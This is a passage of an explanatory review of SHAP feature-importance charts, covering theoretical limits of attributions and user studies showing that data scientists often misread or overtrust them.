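| Claim | How to test it | x₁ in model P | x₂ in model P |
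|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the feature | Change its value in a row and run the model again | Yes | No |
| The prediction needs the feature's information | Train a model without it and compare the predictions | No, x₂ can replace it | No, x₁ already supplies it |
| The feature matters in the world | Change it in reality and observe the outcome | Unknown | Unknown |

Chen and colleagues call interventional SHAP values "true to the model" and observational ones "true to the data", which roughly matches the difference between use and information. But neither version measures need. The observational scores of x₁ and x₂ are both 1, even though neither feature is necessary for the prediction. To find out whether a feature is necessary, a developer has to remove it and retrain the model.

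The claim that a low-scoring feature doesn't matter in the real world is the furthest from what a SHAP value measures. Suppose x₂ records an infection, x₁ records a rash that always comes with it, and model P predicts how many days a patient will be ill. In the SHAP summary plot, the rash has the longest bar and the infection has none. A cream that cleared the rash would lower the predicted number of days but not the actual number. The term "interventional" SHAP can add to the confusion, because the intervention is on the model's input, not on the patient. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, warns against assuming that such tools can identify which features to change to affect an outcome.

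### How much can an attribution reveal about a complex model?

It can be hard to tell from attributions even whether a model uses a feature. For example, in a model with only one feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. If the prediction is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, the SHAP value is 0.1 whether the model's curve is rising, falling or flat at that point.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this for single predictions. They considered someone who uses an attribution to decide between two descriptions of a model's behaviour near a case, such as "responds to this feature" and "doesn't respond". The result covers any method whose scores add up to the prediction minus the average and which scores the features of an additive model separately, as SHAP does. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for moderately large neural networks,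 there are always two models that fit the opposite descriptions but have the same attribution. No rule for reading the attribution can then guarantee better results than random guessing:

```
guaranteed rate of correct "responds" verdicts
  + guaranteed rate of correct "doesn't respond" verdicts   ≤   1
```

A coin flip also reaches a total of 1. These guarantees cover the worst case, and ordinary models might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and wine origins. For 20 cases per network, they tested whether SHAP values could show which features the output was unusually sensitive to, and whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such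 as LIME, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. This is stronger evidence about practice than a constructed example, but it covers neural networks and single predictions, not rankings for boosted trees.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone would have allowed. SHAP values are uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth. A SHAP value depends on the average prediction and on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case being explained. A deep enough tree can keep those quantities fixed while giving any outputs on a finite set of other cases.

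The same is true of a GAM if its curves can jump without limit, because the height of such a curve at one age doesn't constrain its height a day later. But if the trees have a maximum depth, SHAP values become informative. How much a reader can conclude therefore depends on what they already know about the model's complexity. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explanation itself doesn't provide that knowledge.

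These results are about local attributions, but Günther and colleagues extended their result to any finite number of explanations. An aggregate SHAP value summarizes a finite list of local ones, so a reader can't use it to rule out anything that the full list leaves open. The extension concerns what a reader can exclude with certainty, and leaves open whether many explanations could make some models much less likely than others. Günther and colleagues still regard explanations as a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code. Developers normally limit the depth of boosted trees, but a sum of thousands of shallow trees can behave like one very deep tree, and the theory doesn't yet quantify how much information remains in such cases.

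To find out only whether a model responds to a feature, a developer can change the feature's value and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs a reliable test would need for a group of ten features, assuming that the output never changes faster than the inputs. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models whose output shifts by over 1% when the features change by 5%, with no false alarms.

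## Do data scientists understand and question these charts?

A ranked chart's omissions do less harm if its readers know about them. A data scientist who remembers that each bar is an average, and that overlapping features share credit, can check other plots before making a decision. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether people who build models at work do this. They watched 11 data scientists use charts of a model trained on faulty data, then surveyed 197.

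About half the participants used the SHAP package with a gradient-boosted model. The others used InterpretML, free software that trains GAMs and plots their curves. Both tools draw a global ranking of the features, a plot of one feature's effect (a dependence plot in SHAP, a GAM curve in InterpretML) and a local explanation of one prediction. Participants saw all three kinds of chart, so only part of the evidence is about global rankings.

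### Eleven data scientists and six problems

To make the faults realistic, Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their everyday work. They built these problems into the Adult data and recruited 11 participants through an internal company mailing list. Each participant got a notebook with the data, a trained model and one of the two tools, plus a printed tutorial. After exploring freely, they answered ten questions, including six that were each designed to bring out one of the problems.

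To create the fault with ages, the researchers took 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 and replaced their recorded ages with 38, the average in the data. Developers do something similar when they fill the gaps in a column with its average. Because everyone with a replaced age was a high earner, the model learned that being 38 predicts a high income, and the plot for age spiked at 38. A lender using this model would favour 38-year-olds over people of 37 or 39 for no real reason.

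| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly filled values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." listed as different kinds of work | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns with the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
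| Changes over time | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted. Most people passed the last two problems, which call for general judgment more than chart reading, and this raised the average. The first four problems were faults in the data itself, and participants noticed those only 11 times out of a possible 44, an average of one per person.

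They were nevertheless confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave average ratings of 5.6 for how well they understood the charts and 5.0 for whether the explanations were reasonable. These ratings don't measure overconfidence by themselves, because someone can understand a chart without finding a fault in the data. For example, they could see the spike in the age plot without wondering whether the ages are wrong.

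Participants' comments as they worked are more revealing. A GAM user said that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence, admitted not knowing why, and concluded that it made sense. A SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result matched SHAP's on age, and gave confidence ratings of 7. But the test used the same faulty ages the model had learned from, so the match wasn't evidence that the ages were right.

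A developer with only the ranked chart could not have caught this fault, because the bar for age doesn't show the spike. These participants had the plot that does, yet seven of the 11 didn't question the spike. Developers therefore need more than the summary to find some faults, but the extra detail doesn't guarantee that they will notice them. By contrast, the ranked chart itself is misleading for the two education columns, because it splits the credit for education between two bars.

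Kaur and colleagues judged that two participants relied on the tools too little. One, a SHAP user, became sceptical after realizing that it was unclear what the scores meant, and wanted to go back and check every answer. The researchers class this as disuse because the participant eventually gave up on the tool, but the scepticism and the wish to recheck seem a reasonable response to a chart one doesn't understand.

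The exercise had 11 participants and no comparison group working without a tool, so it can't show that the charts caused anyone to miss a fault. A later controlled experiment addressed this question by measuring practitioners' time and accuracy.

### The same exercise at a bank

For a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the exercise with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING. The model predicted whether applicants for a home-equity credit line would repay it. Baghele planted a similar fault by setting the average age of an applicant's credit accounts to the mean, 78 months, for 10% of the good risks.

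Nine of the ten noticed the resulting spike, compared with four of the 11 in the original study. They did no better on the other faults in the data. Two noticed the redundant features, one noticed the duplicate categories, one the arbitrary categories, and one some outliers. They found about two problems each on average. They were less confident than the first group, with average ratings of 4.91 for understanding the explanations and 4.57 for finding them reasonable. They were also much less willing to deploy the model, rating their likelihood of doing so at 2.85 out of 7 on average.

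Part of the difference may come from the data. Most people have ideas about how age and education affect income and can invent a reason for almost any pattern, but few have ideas about a feature called "NetFractionRevolvingBurden". Baghele suspects that more familiar features would have led to more mistakes with the tools. The participants also talked through their answers, which may have brought out doubts that people would not bother to type.

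Noticing a problem didn't always lead to action. One participant called the jump in the plot interesting and asked why it was there, then gave 7 out of 7 both for understanding the explanation and for finding it reasonable. Baghele found that five participants noticed something odd and moved on like this, and that three showed outright over-reliance. Sessions lasted only about an hour, so some of the five might have investigated in a real project. Baghele also judged all the answers alone because the recordings were confidential.

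### Trusting a tool because it is popular or looks good

Several of the 11 participants in the original study trusted their tool partly because other people use it. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another didn't fully understand what SHAP values were but assumed that such a popular tool displayed them for a reason. A GAM user who had never worked with software that visualized a model trusted the tool more because they found its charts very transparent.

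If thousands of people use a package, someone has probably found its worst programming errors. But the problems with ranked charts described so far are not programming errors. A developer can draw the wrong conclusion from a mean absolute SHAP value even when the software calculates it correctly.

None of the data scientists at ING gave popularity as a reason for trust, and two small groups can't show how common this reasoning is. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, thinks it is widespread. In *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in the university's magazine, Cursor, she describes data scientists who see a nice package that many people use and simply import it. They assume an explanation is right if it looks logical, and otherwise look for an obscure reason or put it down to the model's complexity.

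The people who commission models can reason in the same way. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes fieldwork that Passi and Jackson did with a company's data science team in 2018. When the developers presented a model to project managers, the managers judged it "useful" based entirely on its list of important features. Some of the rankings were counterintuitive, and a data scientist reminded the managers that models don't approach data as humans do. That is true, but it can excuse any ranking. The list doesn't test the model if a plausible ranking counts in the model's favour but an implausible one never counts against it.

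### What if the chart is nonsense?

Kaur and colleagues advertised the survey through company mailing lists and on social media. They received 253 responses and kept 197 after removing gibberish and copied answers. Everyone rated their machine-learning experience as at least 3 out of 7. Participants couldn't explore the data themselves, so the survey showed them the results of commands that people in the first study had often run.

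The survey assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

| | Normal charts | Rearranged charts |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 49 people | 51 people |
| SHAP | 51 people | 46 people |

In the rearranged versions, the researchers switched the feature names in the global and local charts so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa. People who judge a model by what its charts contain should doubt these charts, while people who are reassured by the mere presence of a chart would respond the same way to either version. The data had the same faults in all four groups, so even people with normal charts had good reasons to hesitate.

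The researchers publicly registered eight outcomes and their planned comparisons before analysing the responses. In this table, "no difference" means no statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Effect of rearranging the names | GAM compared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four questions about the charts | No difference | Higher |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | No difference | Higher |
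| Cognitive load (NASA-TLX) | No difference | Lower |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower | Lower, but only with rearranged charts |
| Readiness to deploy the model | No difference | No difference |
| Suspicions about the data or model | No difference | No difference |
| Suspicions about the tool | No difference | No difference |

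Rearranging the names unsurprisingly left accuracy unchanged. One question asked for the third most important feature according to the explanation, which anyone can read off a chart even if the chart makes no sense. The drop in confidence in the model is encouraging because it means participants paid some attention to which features were at the top. The drop appeared with both tools and was far too large to be due to chance.

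Yet this doubt didn't carry over into the decision. Across the whole survey, 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness to deploy as low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two-thirds leaned towards deploying it. Few wrote down any suspicion. People with rearranged charts were about as ready to deploy the model as people with normal ones, but a comparison of 100 people with 97 can easily miss a modest effect, smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

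Participants found the explanations themselves just as reasonable with the names rearranged. They may have barely thought about the explanations. But their judgment may also have been sensible, since a faithful chart of a bad model should look strange, and they had no way of knowing that the chart was wrong rather than the model. Even then, someone who believed the chart should have been reluctant to deploy the model.

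Written answers help explain why so many were willing. Most people who gave high ratings relied on intuition from past projects, often after glancing at the performance figures. This was understandable, since both models were about 90% accurate on test data. But the test data came from the same altered dataset, so high accuracy would not expose the false pattern at age 38.

Other participants invented stories to fit the charts. One with normal SHAP charts approved of the model for "correctly" predicting a higher income for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Another, with rearranged charts, explained that a married, college-educated white person with a full-time job would naturally earn a lot. Both stories sound plausible, but the second explained a chart whose labels were wrong, so plausibility is an unreliable check.

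A minority of participants used the charts as their designers intended. One asked what was happening with the 37- and 38-year-olds. Another saw marital status ranked first and asked whether a lender should approve loans for married people and not for single ones. These participants tended to argue against deploying the model. However, the decision was hypothetical, and people might take more care with a model they had to answer for.

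### Few could explain the score

The survey also asked participants to describe the axes of each chart. One axis always showed a score, and a tutorial explained what it was. For a ranked SHAP chart, a good answer would be that the score is the average size of a feature's effect on predictions. Three researchers sorted the answers into four groups:

| Description of the score axis | Global chart | Plot of one feature | Local explanation |
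|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.9% | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Partly accurate | 1.9% | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Repeated the axis title | 48.2% | 43% | 23.4% |
| Did not understand it | 48% | 47.6% | 54.6% |

The survey's most direct evidence about global charts is that only about one participant in 50 could accurately say what the bars measure, and 48% didn't understand them. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the recorded outcomes. Someone who makes that mistake might take a long bar for age to mean that the model predicts high incomes for older people, when it means only that age moves predictions a lot.

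The 1.9% probably underestimates how many people understood the score, because an accurate answer took effort to write and some of the people who only typed "SHAP value" may have known more. The 48% is harder to explain away, since those participants could see the axis title and consult a tutorial.

A participant at ING was similarly confused, and had trouble judging the global ranking because they thought it showed "just the positive impact" of each feature, when the bars count negative effects too.

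Many participants in the survey also overestimated what the tools could do. Some planned to use the charts to check automatically for social bias, which no interpretability tool could do at the time. The data scientists at ING did better. From a list of 11 possible capabilities, they most often chose the six that the tools had.

Even people who know that a score means "importance" may have the wrong kind of importance in mind. In 2022, Collaris, Weerts and colleagues studied data scientists' ideas about local feature importance. According to Cursor, many of those they interviewed expected something that the methods don't provide. Some expected a single score to combine two measures that come from different families of methods: how the prediction responds to a slight change in a feature, and how it changes when the feature's value is removed or replaced with other values.

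SHAP belongs to the second family, so a feature can have a high score even where the model's curve is flat. A data scientist who expects the first kind of importance will wrongly think that the prediction there is sensitive to small changes in the feature. Averaging the scores into a bar for the whole dataset doesn't correct this mistake.

These readers wrongly assume that a small change to an important feature will always change the prediction. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this property "actionability" in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, and note that SHAP scores don't always have it.

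### Why did GAM users do better?

GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, felt more confident about them and reported less mental effort, with both normal and rearranged charts. Kaur and colleagues conclude that GAM-based explanations are easier to understand than SHAP-based ones. The finding held in two separate comparisons on outcomes chosen in advance, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but its cause is harder to establish.

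The two groups saw charts of different models. The researchers wanted to use one GAM for both tools, but calculating SHAP values for it took too long, so the SHAP group saw charts of boosted trees. The models were almost equally accurate, but boosted trees can contain interactions, which turn the plot of a feature from a single curve into a cloud of dots. Some of the SHAP group's extra difficulty may therefore have come from the model rather than from SHAP.

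The charts also had different designs. InterpretML ranks the features' contributions to a single prediction, while the SHAP group saw a force plot, which places the contributions end to end along one line to show how they push the prediction up or down. One of the original 11 participants complained of needing calipers to read it. In two experiments by Collaris and colleagues, 546 people answered questions about predicted house prices using SHAP values drawn in different ways. Simple bar charts worked as well as waterfall plots, in which each bar starts where the last one ended, while force plots seemed to do worse. The participants were members of the public reading local explanations, so this is indirect evidence about data scientists, but it does suggest that a better drawing of the same SHAP values would have narrowed the gap.

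The comparison provides little evidence about global charts in particular, because only one of the four blocks of questions was about the global ranking and the accuracy score pools all four. InterpretML and SHAP both draw a global ranking, and GAM users may have gained their advantage entirely on the other charts.

There is also a potential conflict of interest. Five of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, and the company's page for *Interpreting Interpretability* credits Microsoft Research with the GAM algorithm associated with InterpretML. Registering the comparisons in advance left less room for choosing favourable results, but the choice of charts could still have favoured one tool. At ING, the five GAM users reported slightly less mental effort than the five SHAP users (59 against 63 out of 100), a difference too small to mean much with ten people.

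### Confidence, accuracy and experience

In the survey, people who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. A manager choosing someone to read a chart would therefore do better to pick a confident person than to pick at random.

But a group can be overconfident even if its most confident members are its most accurate, because the correlation would stay the same if everyone raised their rating by one point. Some of the correlation may come from combining users of the two tools, since GAM users had both higher confidence and higher accuracy. The accuracy questions tested chart reading, such as finding the third feature in a ranking. A person can do this without knowing what the score is, and the answers about the axes suggest that many did.

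Participants who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Those with longer experience and those with higher accuracy also gave the model lower ratings for deployment. Among the confidence ratings, belief that the explanations were reasonable was the strongest positive predictor of readiness to deploy, and each extra point went with a 0.37-point increase. Rearranging the names had left this belief unchanged, which may partly explain why readiness didn't fall either.

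These analyses were exploratory, and some of the relationships are weaker than the researchers' wording implies. They describe experience as "strongly negatively correlated" with confidence in the explanations and in the model, but the correlations are −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation, respectively. Correlations this weak leave many exceptions. One participant with two months of experience worried that the spike in the late thirties described a very specific group of people, who would soon grow older. Another, with four years, looked at rearranged charts and saw no warning signs.

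A follow-up from Kaur's group at the University of Minnesota makes the role of experience look even more complicated. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 experts and 11 novices using SHAP on data about Titanic passengers. The participants then answered ten questions about the data and model. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. Average confidence was about 6 out of 7 in both groups. The experts were experienced only relative to the novices, as nobody in the study was over 30.

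The two groups made different mistakes. Novices studied every plot closely and treated SHAP's output as the truth. One sensibly checked the explanation of an individual prediction against a dependence plot, but misremembered the plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, and accepted the prediction because it seemed to fit. Another novice had correctly read the plots as showing that women were more likely to survive.

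Experts skimmed the plots and relied on their own hypotheses, which they often wrote code to test. They distrusted simple bar plots, which one expert called "too simplistic", and preferred dense charts that let them compare cases and draw their own conclusions. Novices found those charts cluttered. When a plot showed a strange pattern caused by unusual data points, several experts wrongly blamed SHAP and took the pattern as a reason to use the tool less. Only two recognized that the problem lay in the data and model, and that SHAP had helped to reveal it.

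## What happens when developers see several summaries instead of one?

The experts in Naqvi and colleagues' Titanic study distrusted simple bar plots, but experienced developers can distrust a chart and still use it. In the summer of 2020, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers about their everyday work with interpretability tools. They recruited the developers through mailing lists and message boards at their own institution, through referrals, and by writing to people who had blogged about SHAP or InterpretML or contributed to either tool. The researchers hadn't set out to study global rankings, but all ten developers used the ranking by mean absolute value.

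Some developers used the ranking to get an overall sense of what a model had learned, either to debug it or to decide whether it was credible. Some checked that the top features were the ones they expected. Developers also used the ranking to choose which features to study in depth and to tell other people what a model had learned.

A developer who expects age to matter and finds it at the bottom of the ranked chart has good reason to investigate. Using the chart to choose which features to study is riskier, because a feature like capital loss can rank too low to attract attention.

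Some of the ten developers knew about such problems. One called the ranking "somewhat arbitrary" because there are so many measures of importance, but still valued it as a check that a model relied on reasonable features. Some pointed out that the average neglects rare features with a large influence. Others found it hard to describe a model to colleagues in more depth than a bar chart allows. These developers still used the chart, although they were much better informed than the survey participants who could not say what the bars measure.

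### The same questions, with one ranking and then four

Seven of the ten agreed to a second interview of about an hour, in which they worked through two notebooks. Three who regularly worked with medical data got the model that predicts the risk of death, and the other four got the income model. Both notebooks described the data and included a beeswarm plot and a dependence plot for every feature. The first notebook ranked the features only in the usual bar chart. The second added rankings by range, typical range and frequency in the top three, with a note on how each statistic works and what it might be good for.

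With each notebook, participants said what they thought the model had learned, how they would explain this to someone who doesn't develop models, and what they would do next to debug it. They controlled the screen and thought aloud as they explored.

All participants saw the single ranking first. Researchers often reverse the order for half the participants so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. Okeson and colleagues kept the order fixed because they wanted to watch people use the normal chart and then see whether the additional rankings changed their views. If they had reversed the order, participants who had just seen four rankings could not have given a fresh reading of one.

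Participants used the four rankings in two main ways. Some looked for features that ranked high on all of them, and some looked for features whose position changed.

| Participant | Years in machine learning | Model | Looked for agreement | Looked into disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, PhD student | 2 | Risk of death | | Yes |
| P2, PhD student | 1 | Risk of death | | Yes |
| P5, data scientist | 2 | Income | Yes | |
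| P6, medical doctor and PhD student | 4 | Risk of death | Yes | Yes |
| P7, research scientist | 6 | Income | Yes | Yes |
| P8, data scientist | 4 | Income | | Yes |
| P10, machine-learning practitioner | 3 | Income | | |

P6 and P7 each described trying to "flatten" the four rankings into one list of features that ranked high in all of them. P5 had named age as important after seeing the first notebook. When age also appeared near the top of the new rankings, P5 became more confident about telling other people it was important.

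Looking into disagreements between summaries led to more specific discoveries. P8 first listed capital gain among the most influential features because it ranked third by mean absolute value. With the second notebook, P8 noticed that capital gain ranked lower by how often it appeared in the top three, and concluded that a few outliers were raising its average.

P2 started from the ranking of features by how often they appeared in the top three, looked more closely at diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading), and found a group of patients with values below 20. Those values are hardly realistic, so P2 suspected missing data or entry errors. Of the seven participants, P2 had the least experience with machine learning but worked with medical data. A data scientist from retail might not have noticed anything odd in the same plot.

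Participants didn't agree on which ranking was best for which task, and they mostly followed the notebook's suggestions. For instance, its note on the range mentioned finding extreme outliers, and P2 used the range to look for bad white blood cell values. The discovery about blood pressure is more impressive because the note on frequency in the top three didn't mention data errors.

### Doubts about the first answers

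With the first notebook, most participants described the model by naming a few features from the top of the chart. They typically concentrated on three to five features when exploring the model. With the second notebook, they began to doubt these simple answers. P6 said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" for how important each feature was. P2 described moving from a single number for importance to a distribution, and learning how a feature's importance could change from case to case.

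Participants could have learned much of this from the first notebook. Its beeswarm plot showed the spread of every displayed feature's scores, and one of its dependence plots showed the strange blood pressures. P2 said the new rankings gave similar information to the beeswarm plot but were much easier to read. That fits Okeson and colleagues' view that the information in the detailed plots was not noticeable enough.

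Some of the doubt may also have come from taking another look, rather than from what the new charts contained. By the time participants saw the new rankings, they had already spent part of an hour with the model and were answering the same three questions again. Being asked a question twice suggests that the first answer was incomplete. No group saw the first notebook twice, so it is unclear whether a second look at the beeswarm plot alone would have raised similar doubts.

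### Is a less confident developer a better-informed one?

Okeson and colleagues hoped that the extra rankings would make developers less confident in an overly simple understanding of the model and give them a more nuanced one. The interviews are good evidence that some participants became less confident. But the researchers didn't score anyone's understanding against known answers, so they couldn't measure whether participants had been overconfident or came to understand the model better.

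The earlier example of people who are 85% sure on average but right only 60% of the time shows why this matters. Suppose they are developers who have seen one chart, and that after seeing four they are only 65% sure. This could mean any of three things:

| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Confidence minus correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one chart | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| After four, if understanding is unchanged | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
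| After four, if the charts confuse them | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| After four, if understanding improves | 65% | 80% | −15 points |

Developers who have seen several summaries would express the same doubt to an interviewer in three different cases. They may know no more than before but judge their knowledge better. They may understand less and be as overconfident as before. Or they may understand the model better but have become underconfident.

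The quotes from the seven interviews fit more than one of these cases. P8 gave up a misleading belief about capital gain for a specific reason, which looks like better understanding. P7, the most experienced of the seven, became "a little confused" and wasn't sure which of the four plots to trust. That uncertainty rests on a misunderstanding, because the four rankings don't contradict each other. Capital gain moves predictions a lot on average but is a leading influence for only a minority, so a developer who understood the statistics could believe both charts.

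Confused developers can also choose between explanations arbitrarily. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then showed 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently it came out, rather than the explanation shown. Another third appealed to intuition.

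Krishna and colleagues studied disagreements between different methods' explanations of single predictions. Fourteen of their participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Half of the fourteen resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and five had no way of resolving them. Only two suggested an independent check, such as measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. When the explanations come from different methods, one may be worse than the other. Disagreements between summaries of the same SHAP values should be easier to resolve, because a developer can open the feature's plot and see what caused them.

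An experiment in which the correct answers were known shows that distrust can grow without any clear gain in accuracy. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people online to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the same model's predictions, eight of which were wrong. One group also saw highlighted words that supported each prediction. Another group saw those words, a second model's opposite prediction, and the words that supported that prediction.

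People who saw the second model's case trusted the predictions less and followed fewer of the wrong ones, but their accuracy was not significantly different. Each review had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction got that review right. If accuracy really stayed the same, people must have lost as many right answers by rejecting correct predictions as they gained by rejecting wrong ones. But each group had only about 45 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

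Another group saw words for and against each prediction, all taken from the first model. They followed more of the wrong predictions than people who saw evidence from a second model. A developer with four rankings is in a similar position, since all four describe the same model. But the comparison is loose, because Reingold and colleagues tested members of the public on single predictions about text.

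### What agreement between rankings can hide

P5 became more confident about age because several rankings placed it near the top. P5 could reasonably conclude that age's high rank didn't depend on one choice of statistic. But the four statistics summarize the same SHAP values, so any problem with those values or with the model could affect all four.

Part of the agreement is also mathematical. In a GAM, the SHAP values of each feature average to zero, so positive and negative scores balance. It follows that:

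```
range  ≥  2 × mean absolute value
```

For a given bar length in the usual chart, the range is smallest when half the people have one score and the other half have its exact opposite, as with feature A in the earlier example. A long bar therefore guarantees a fairly large range, so finding a feature near the top of both rankings confirms less than it seems to.

The rankings can also all be misleading in the same way. If a model has learned a false pattern from wrongly filled ages, all four statistics summarize that flawed model. If one of two overlapping features gets most of the credit by chance, it will probably rank above the other on every list until the developer retrains the model. In the ring example of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, every SHAP value of a feature the model uses is zero, so the feature's mean absolute value, range and typical range are also zero. P6 wanted to begin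 with features that were "robustly important" across the rankings, but agreement across rankings shows only that a feature ranks high whichever summary is used.

Different attribution methods can agree with each other but conflict with other evidence about a model. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, built a tool that displays the results of two SHAP algorithms and LIME alongside rules extracted from the model's decision trees. In a credit risk model, all three attribution methods agreed about a feature recording other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite. The rules aren't necessarily right, since the tool counts how many of them involve a value, not how much they change predictions. Still, the conflict gives a developer a reason to investigate, which the three matching attributions alone would not have done. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues add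 that agreement between methods doesn't prove that a pattern is correct or causal.

### How much can seven interviews establish?

The interviews show that people who already knew these tools could change how they described a model after seeing other summaries of the same scores, and that a disagreement between rankings can lead someone to discover a real peculiarity in the model or data. Because both findings are about what can happen, one clear case is enough to support each.

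These seven participants can't show how common it is for developers to look into disagreements. Five of them did, but even if the seven had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with anything from 29% to 96% of developers doing so. They weren't a random sample, because the researchers sought experienced users, partly among people who wrote about the tools or contributed to them, and the seven were those willing to come back.

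The researchers' expectations could also have influenced the analysis. They hoped to see confidence fall, and only one of them labelled the passages where participants' answers had changed, although all of them then worked on the themes. Half of the team had also worked on *Interpreting Interpretability*, which recommended tools that counteract overly simple explanations. The quotes let readers check some of the team's judgments, but there are no confidence ratings from before and after to compare.

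Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with more participants or with scored questions. In one of the closest recent studies, the evaluation of XALIGN, three specialists used the tool on weather data. All three agreed that it would help them avoid over-trusting a model, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The evaluation did not compare XALIGN with a simpler display or use a scored test of what the participants had learned about the model, so it also can't show whether their caution was well placed.

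### The cost in time

The most common objection to the four rankings was that comparing them might take too long. Participants wondered whether the extra rankings would speed up their work or slow it down. P7 said that people in industry are often short of time, and that "it might be easy to just not explore these other things". The interview had made P7 want to be more vigilant, but whether that happened would depend on having enough time.

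This was a prediction, since nobody timed the tasks with one ranking or with four. Okeson and colleagues think participants may have been too pessimistic, because they were seeing the rankings for the first time and used them for less than an hour. Four bar charts take longer to read than one, but P2 found them easier than the beeswarm plot, and they take far less time than opening a dependence plot for every feature. These comparisons could be different for models with many more features, which Okeson and colleagues didn't test.

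## Do interpretability tools make practitioners less careful?

The developers who compared four rankings worried about how long it would take, but a single chart may be so quick to read that people look no further. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024) by giving interpretability tools to only some practitioners, a comparison the 2020 study lacked.

The 119 participants had used machine learning for 40 months on average, and most worked as data scientists, developers or researchers. They explored the Adult data in an online notebook. The data had two of the faults from the 2020 study, the ages set to 38 and the two columns about education. One group had a trained model but no tool. Two groups had ordinary charts, one with InterpretML's charts of a GAM and the other with SHAP charts of boosted trees. The other two had interactive dashboards, Microsoft's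 Explanation Dashboard for the GAM and Google's What-If Tool for the boosted trees. The dashboards let users filter the data, or edit a case and watch the prediction change. The researchers hoped that this interaction would make people think harder.

Participants answered five multiple-choice questions as they explored. One asked which feature they would remove if they had to remove one, which is a question about the global ranking. Another asked which age range was most likely to have a high income, which calls for a plot of one feature across the dataset. The other three were about individual people, such as why the model had misclassified someone. So only one of the five questions tested the ranked bar chart, and no group saw that chart alone.

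| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

Kaur and colleagues report that people with interpretability tools took a fifth as much time as people without them and were 17% less accurate. The 17% is a difference in percentage points, between 59% accuracy without a tool and about 42% with one, so people with tools gave more than a quarter fewer correct answers. The researchers preregistered these comparisons, and each of the four tool groups was significantly faster and less accurate than the group without a tool.

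The group a participant was in accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy, 13% in time and 34% in effort. Kaur and colleagues call all three effects large, although the first two fall just short of the 14% they give as the usual threshold. The gap in accuracy between the SHAP group and the group without a tool is still large, at about one standard deviation.

The difference in time is harder to interpret than the drop in accuracy, which is better evidence of a problem. People without a tool had to write and run code, which takes time however careful you are. Their times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes, so a few very slow people may have raised the average.

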